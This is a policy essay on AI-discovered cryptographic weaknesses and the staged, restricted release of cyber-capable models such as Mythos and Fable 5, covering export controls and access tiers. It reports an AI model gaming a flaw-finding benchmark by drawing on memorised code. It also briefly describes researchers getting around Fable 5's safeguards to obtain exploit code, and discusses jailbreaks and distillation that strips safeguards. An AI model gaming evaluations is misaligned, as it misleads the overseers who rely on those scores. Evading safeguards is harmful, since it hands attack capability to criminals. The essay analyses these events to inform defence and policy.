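On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office warned about weaknesses in current cryptography. They did not name the affected methods or set new deadlines, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Anthropic had published its lattice papers two days earlier, but it was unclear whether the agencies meant those. The eight companies that backed the call to migrate that evening were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

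On Thursday, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. None of the three had publicly confirmed or denied the request by the next day, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The *Financial Times* separately reported that unpublished discoveries, rather than the lattice papers, had prompted the NSA's warning. Google and Mozilla also announced that day that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve.

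On Saturday 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They did not mention the reported request to pause, but they defended testing their models on cryptography. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this defence as a sign that the work was continuing.

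VandeHei gave more details on Sunday 6 December, in an article that interstice (2026) copied to the forum LessWrong. He wrote that private talks had been under way since the summer, and that Google had also reported progress, though less than the other two. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. It was unclear whether all of them had paused. His account sounds more alarming than the companies' statement, but both could be true if an attack would take more computing power than most attackers have.

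| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately |
| What they concern | Lattice problems behind two of the new post-quantum standards | Some of the cryptography that now protects the internet, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| Danger today | None known at the key sizes in use | No immediate threat to the public, according to the companies |
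| What the public has | Four papers with proofs, and an independent assessment | Confirmation that the weaknesses exist, a list of what they do not affect, and advice to migrate |
| What remains secret | Possibly some minor results, since Anthropic said it was publishing the "most impactful" papers | The methods, the affected systems and the exact dates of discovery |

### Acting on a warning without details

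Defenders can do a good deal with a warning like this, even if they don't know how the attack works. They can list where they use cryptography, upgrade their servers and isolate equipment that they can't update. OpenAI and Anthropic brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. The earlier dates are better evidence of urgency than any statement's wording, because the two companies know the details and moving sooner costs them money.

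Without the details, organisations will find it harder to decide what to do first. The American deadlines put key agreement a year ahead of signatures, which makes sense if the main worry is that saved messages will be decrypted. If the new weaknesses made it easy to forge software updates, some organisations would be wiser to replace their signatures first. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA also suggested established methods with larger keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet move. An outsider can't tell whether the agency chose that size because of the new findings or was repeating older advice.

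Knowing which tasks to do first matters most to organisations with few staff. A large bank can work on everything at once, but a small water company may have only one engineer, who has to choose. The companies and agencies could help by ranking the tasks, without explaining the mathematics behind the ranking.

### What the warning tells attackers

Attackers can also learn from what the companies ruled out. Only a few families of public-key cryptography are in wide use, and the statement of 5 December excluded NIST's new standards. On 2 December, the investor Nic Carter had suggested that the NSA's warning could be explained by either a faster way to factor numbers or compute discrete logarithms on ordinary computers, or concern about the lattice papers. The companies have since ruled out the second explanation, but this does not prove the first, which neither they nor the NSA have confirmed.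 In its guidance, the NSA lists methods to remove but does not say that anyone has weakened them. Attackers could make similar guesses from Google and Mozilla's decision to move away from P-256.

These clues probably help attackers less than they seem to. Anyone capable of finding such a weakness would have started with RSA and elliptic curves anyway, because they protect so much. The news that a search can succeed is more useful. Suppose a rival laboratory thinks that a $10 million search has a 5% chance of finding an attack. It would have to spend $200 million on average for each success. If the announcement raises its estimate to 50%, the average cost falls to $20 million, and a search that looked wasteful becomes attractive. (These figures are invented.)

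Complete silence would have avoided this, but migration would have continued at its old pace while the rumours spread. Since the rival still has to find the method for itself, a warning without details seems better than either silence or full publication, provided that defenders use the time to migrate. The warning becomes less useful the longer they take, and the equipment that is hardest to replace will still be in use when the rival has had the most time to find the method.

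### Whether to slow the research

The NSA has not publicly explained why it asked for a pause, so its reasons must be inferred from press reports. The clearest is that some intelligence officials, according to VandeHei, feared China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. If the laboratories have found weaknesses but have not yet built complete attacks, stopping now would leave less to steal. Delay also helps somewhat because many saved messages become less sensitive with age and more systems finish migrating each year.

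*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing cryptographic discoveries, though it supports careful disclosure when one threatens systems in use, particularly if people need time to prepare. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, reasons that people trust a cryptographic method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so less research means less reason for trust. She also argues that nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a handful of laboratories, and that a pause by legitimate researchers would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as *Fortune* disclosed with her essay.

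The case for a pause depends largely on how far behind adversaries are. If they would find the same weaknesses within a few months, a pause gains little time and may deprive defenders of a warning. If they are years behind, their most likely way to get an attack is to steal it from a leading laboratory, so the case for not building one is stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic reached their findings separately, which suggests that other groups with similar models could do so too. This is less informative about groups with weaker models.

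The two sides may also disagree less than the word "pause" suggests. The NSA reportedly left room for a small team to continue, and Goldwasser would welcome closer coordination with national security agencies. Once defenders know they have to abandon a method, they learn little they need from a faster attack on it, apart from how urgently to move, while anyone who stole the attack would gain a great deal. Research on the replacements is much more valuable, because a flaw in ML-KEM would do far less damage if found now than after the whole internet had adopted it. HAWK's designers learned of their flaw before the scheme was widely adopted. A sensible compromise would be to confine work on faster attacks against outgoing methods to a few people and keep research on the replacements as open as possible.

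Chris Peikert, a cryptographer in the review group, has asked AI companies to give academics access to their strongest models, with enough computing time to test cryptographic methods, and to publish the attacks that failed. If a model spent a month trying to break ML-KEM and failed, that would be useful evidence that the standard is sound, and publishing it would help attackers very little. But OpenAI and Anthropic are now strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with attacks on widely used cryptography. Unless the companies make exceptions, those safeguards will also hinder academics.

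A small team that reports to the NSA would also give the agency early knowledge of each new weakness, which it could use for spying. Including independent cryptographers in the team would reduce this risk.

### Proving a result without revealing it

If the finder keeps the method secret, everyone else has to take its word that the weakness is real. A hash commitment proves when the finder wrote the method down, but not that the method works.

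A demonstration can provide better evidence. To test a claimed attack on RSA, an expert secretly picks two large prime numbers and gives the finder only their product. If the finder returns the two primes, the attack works on numbers of that size, and the expert has learned nothing about how it works. For a signature method, the expert can create a new key and ask the finder to forge a signature on a sentence the expert chooses on the spot. The expert has to set the challenge because a finder who chose the number could already know its factors.

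This works only if the finder has enough computing power to run the attack. If not, the finder can demonstrate it on smaller keys, as Anthropic did with HAWK-256, but someone then has to judge how much more computing power larger keys would require, which usually means studying the method. The finder has to choose experts whom it trusts to keep the secret and whom the public trusts to report on it honestly. According to HeadTopics, the technical director of Britain's NCSC has vouched for the discovery behind the December warning, but what he or his colleagues saw is not public. The Cryptography Incident Review Group could do the same job more independently, but its assessment of 30 November covered only the lattice papers.

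A zero-knowledge proof, which Zcash uses to check hidden payments, can convince people that a claim about a secret is true without showing them the secret. For example, suppose a ring-shaped corridor has one entrance and a locked door at the far side, and Ana says she knows the code for the door. She walks in and turns left or right while Ben waits outside, where he can't see which way she goes. Ben then calls out the side he wants her to come back from. She can always do this if she knows the code, but otherwise she can do it only when she happens to have picked that side, which is half the time. Someone without the code would have about a one in a million chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, so 20 successful rounds give Ben strong evidence that Ana knows the code without revealing it to him.

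In the mathematical version, the finder first commits to the secret method and then answers random challenges about it. A hash function can generate the challenges, so the finder can publish a single proof that anyone can check. The proof shows that a public checking program would accept the hidden method. For a quantum attack, the hidden method could be a *circuit*, the list of operations the quantum computer would perform. The checking program could count the operations and test the circuit's outputs on sample inputs.

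In 2026 Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support an estimate of the quantum computer needed to break elliptic-curve cryptography. It kept the result itself secret to prevent misuse, but this backfired, according to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*. Even a perfect proof of this kind is risky, because competitors learn from it that a better attack exists and have a figure to match. A mistake in the checking program could also let a false claim pass.

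A zero-knowledge proof suits a finder who is willing to say exactly what the attack does, because the public has to know the claim to check it. The claim might be that a hidden method breaks a particular elliptic curve in fewer than a certain number of steps. OpenAI and Anthropic have not named the affected systems or said how much work an attack would take, so a useful proof of their findings would reveal more to attackers than their statement did.

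## Who should have the findings and the tools first

A company can keep a flaw secret and still put it within anyone's reach by releasing the AI model that found it. Embargoes and deadlines apply to individual vulnerabilities. Releasing a model that can find thousands of them is a separate decision, and it can make the embargoes pointless.

### How a release can undo an embargo

Suppose the finder of the Pantry flaw agrees to keep it secret for 30 days, and on the first day the company behind the model puts the model on general sale. This doesn't break the embargo, but anyone can now run the same model on Pantry's code. At the illustrative rediscovery rate of 1% a day, the chance that someone else finds the flaw within 30 days is 26%. If the release leads to ten times as many equally good searches, the rate rises to 10% a day and the chance to 95%. The release also raises the risk for every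 other embargoed flaw that the model can find, whereas publishing the Pantry flaw would have exposed only Pantry.

Pantry's volunteers would also have the model and might find the flaw first. But access helps them only if they have time to run the model and fix the flaws it finds.

Withholding a model achieves little if weaker models can find the same flaws. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, mentions the security company AISLE's claim that even some small models that anyone can download recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Claude Mythos Preview. Recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding a new one, but Epoch AI thought earlier models were already very good at discovery. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at building exploits, but could not tell how much better the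 model was at finding flaws. Restricting the model therefore probably delayed working exploits more than it delayed rediscovery of the flaws.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose a *staged release*, in which a small group gets the model first. When it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), access went to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to search their own code and open-source projects, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic.

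At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz reported that the partners themselves had pushed for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets. But the rule could stop a bank that found a flaw in common software from warning a smaller bank that used it.

Anthropic loosened the terms in May. Partners may now share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, maintainers, the press and the public, as long as they follow the usual disclosure practices. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks. His letter apparently arrived after the company had begun telling partners about the change, so the earlier pressure from financial regulators is a likelier cause. Sharing is still voluntary, though American banks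 with access have passed findings to community and regional banks without it.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most partners could affect over 100 million people. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and NATO also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

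In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the automatic blocks on security work for approved users. The program previously offered one level of access to less powerful models. It now has three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The last column below shows how often Claude Opus 5.5 completed a simulated attack in Anthropic's own tests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*.

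| Access | Who can apply | Work it allows | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Not needed | Reviewing one's own code, patching known flaws | 0 of 50 |
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | 34 of 50 |
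| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each, reviewed with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Not reported |

Existing Glasswing members moved to the top tier without a new review for the models they already used. An independent researcher with a paid account and a passport can expect an answer about Defense Access in two days, but can't apply for a higher tier. Defense Access is enough to confirm a flaw but doesn't cover writing exploits, which researchers sometimes need to convince a doubtful vendor.

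### What the 129,000 leaves out

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026. Anthropic's own scans of open-source code found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws, about a quarter, had a critical or high rating.

Anthropic says these totals are probably too low because only some partners supplied data. Even if all of the roughly 200 partners had done so, the average would be about 645 flaws each in four months, a lot of work for any security team.

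More seriously, the totals don't show how many flaws the partners fixed. They also don't show how many flaws were in products that other people use, how many partners found the same flaw in shared software, or how many flaws an older model would have caught. Companies may also define "verified" differently. The curl maintainers accepted most of one batch of AI findings as real bugs but only a few as vulnerabilities, and a partner with a lower threshold could have counted them all. The 129,000 figure is good evidence that the partners used the model heavily, but weak evidence that their customers are safer.

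### The restrictions of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both to foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

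The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist to whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, thought the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the report described, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

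The government gave few details when it defended the order publicly. A Commerce under secretary told lawmakers that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global reported. The order even cut off access to Mythos 5 for parts of the National Security Agency, which had been using Mythos through Glasswing, according to a Nextgov/FCW report cited by GovCon Wire.

OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure, without an export order. After officials asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, it previewed the model on 26 June to a few partners whose names it had shared with the government.

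| Model | Restriction | Who could use it meanwhile | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Commerce order, 12 June | No customers | Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, and public access returned the next day |
| Mythos 5 | The same order | No customers until 26 June, then over 100 US companies and agencies | Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, but access was still limited to some US organisations on 9 July |
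| GPT-5.6 Sol | Government request | About 20 partners | OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, after government approval |

To bring Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result an uneasy truce in which Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its future models. Defenders in other countries had to wait longer for Mythos 5. By late August, Anthropic was widening access through security companies, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

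#### Was it legal?

The US Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions cited in it.

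One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers military-intelligence use by people from listed countries such as Russia and China. But the letter covered foreigners of every nationality, without an explanation of which military-intelligence uses the models served. The other, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), provides for interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. That provision fits better, but Commerce still had to show that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it.

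Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that being able to access a technology does not by itself count as a release.

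The best reply is that a rival could collect a huge number of the model's answers and use them to train its own, which is called *distillation*. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that this is enough to count as releasing the technology, because the rules on exports to foreigners inside the country exempt a program's machine-readable form, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The objection is weaker for any foreign employees who handle the model's weights, since that probably does release the technology.

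A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. The withdrawal left the legal question unresolved, so Commerce could try the same argument against another model. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure group disclose.io, complained that there was no published technical threshold for such a recall and no visible way to appeal. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wants a law that sets out the process.

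The company has since started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging such bypasses. It would score how much a bypass lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how much effort an attack still needs and how easily others could learn the bypass. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. The scale needs outside review because the companies it judges are writing it, but it would at least give officials a more precise basis for debate.

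### Defenders first

Anthropic argues for early access because defenders need time. If a browser's developers have the model for three months before criminals do, they can repair the flaws it finds and check new code before releasing it. Simon Willison (2026), a developer who doesn't work for Anthropic, found the restriction necessary for the same reason. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, he pointed to Anthropic's claim that the whole software industry needed time to prepare.

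Chris Meserole told Congress that getting these abilities to defenders first is among the most effective responses to AI-enabled attacks. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) also argued that the models followed a trend that had been visible for years. That weakens the case for treating them as an emergency, but it supports planning a head start for defenders, because companies can anticipate the next model.

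The other argument is that approved users are accountable. Anthropic checks who they are, normally keeps records of what they do with the model, and can withdraw access. But anyone can download and run the weights of an *open-weight* model, so nobody can withdraw access to it, and users can remove its safeguards.

### Wider release

The critics mainly object to who is left out. In June, *Policy Pulse* complained that the vetted defenders did not include independent researchers or the people who run disclosure programs. The October program partly addresses this by admitting individuals to its lowest tier.

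Small organisations have a stronger complaint. Meserole supports giving defenders early access, but he singled out small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government as especially exposed. Skilled attackers used to ignore many of them because they weren't worth the effort, but automation reduces that effort. A town's water company probably hasn't joined Glasswing. It benefits if its suppliers use the model well, but it can't use the early access to check its own systems. Anthropic concedes much of this. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

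OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that government control of access, which the company had just experienced, should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and foreign partners who need them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", DW reported. The administration had not revealed how it chose the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5.

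Letting a company pick the customers also has drawbacks. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion, and it charged Glasswing partners for Mythos Preview once their credits ran out. Google and Microsoft, which were in the first group, could secure their products before smaller competitors had the same chance. The Next Web reported critics' concern that the looser sharing rules might increase this advantage, because partners could now decide what to share and with whom. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work. Six months later, Anthropic was still judging the applications, and it judged the most sensitive ones together with the US government.

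### How long the lead lasts

A head start is worth less if others catch up quickly. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models with the leading closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On long attacks against simulated networks, it was nearly seven months behind. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

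AISI warned that this did not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview, which had made an unusually large jump. Evidence since then is mixed:

- In July, a British and American study gave Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, as reported by Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.
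- By October, GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios set by the testing company Irregular and refused none of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun the same progression with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.
- In November, an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks in two network attack tests by the company Vals. Daybreak, an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners, completed 81%, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*.

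These tests measure attacks on networks more than the discovery of new flaws, and scores for discovery can be misleading. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the code. Remembering the original code can help a model spot a newly planted flaw, but not one that was already in the original.

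The open model GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on the browser exploit benchmark within about seven months of the April announcement, but Mythos Preview's lead over open models has lasted longer on other tasks. Anthropic's June forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months looks about right.

An attack in the Vals tests cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. The head of Vals, Rayan Krishnan, thinks low prices will draw defenders to open models, and that restrictions on closed models may work less well than their developers hoped. Defenders and criminals whom Anthropic turns away can now get a fairly good substitute.

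### Whether selected defenders fixed more

Epoch AI counted the serious flaws in the CVE entries of 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Companies often publish an entry along with the fix, so they had probably repaired many of these flaws. But Epoch AI did not count repairs, and it could not separate the effect of the model's skill from that of the sudden rise in spending on searches. Large companies might have achieved much of the same increase by spending as much on an older model.

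In curl, by contrast, Mythos Preview found only one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools his project had already used. For well-tested code like curl's, early access to the best model may matter less than having used the previous one.

Nobody has published the comparison that would settle the question, which is how many serious flaws Glasswing partners and similar organisations without access each fixed within, say, 90 days. Anthropic could supply the partners' number if they agreed. The available figures show that selected defenders *found* far more flaws. In open-source projects, where Anthropic does count patches, repairs have lagged far behind reports.

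### Whether restricted tools leak

People can gain access to a model's restricted abilities without stealing its weights. Users may get around the safeguards, as the Amazon researchers did on a small scale. As of 30 June, nobody was known to have found a *universal jailbreak* for Fable 5, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. Another way is distillation, which is slower and harder to notice. According to Meserole, it passes on a model's abilities without its safeguards, and if the new model is then released openly, criminals can use it freely.

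One alarming story about Mythos was apparently a misunderstanding. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had described the model breaking into classified systems. According to GovCon Wire, an official later explained that the agency had been testing its own internal networks with permission.

Too little information is public to show how well the restrictions have held overall. Anthropic's October totals count the flaws that partners found, but include no figures for stolen accounts, misuse by approved users or attempts to copy the model. If 200 organisations each filled their 25 places in the top tier, 5,000 people would have the least restricted version. Anthropic requires those organisations to use managed devices, background checks and phishing-resistant logins, which should help. With that many users, it would still be unwise to assume that nobody will ever lose control of an account.

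### Making use of a short lead

If a lead lasts roughly half a year, giving defenders a few months with a new model makes sense, but withholding the model for much longer is hard to justify. Officials had time to test GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards in the 13 days between its preview and its public release, but 20 partners could not have repaired much in that time.

A company could announce the date of wider access in advance, as people who find vulnerabilities do with disclosure deadlines, and postpone it only for a stated reason. Being a big customer would not be enough to qualify for early access, and the company could reserve some early places for maintainers whose code many others depend on and for response teams in countries without a large technology industry.

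Early access also needs to come with help for repairs. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The $35 million fund for open-source developers that it announced in August also consists of credits. Developers can use credits to find flaws and write patches, but not to pay a maintainer to review the patches.
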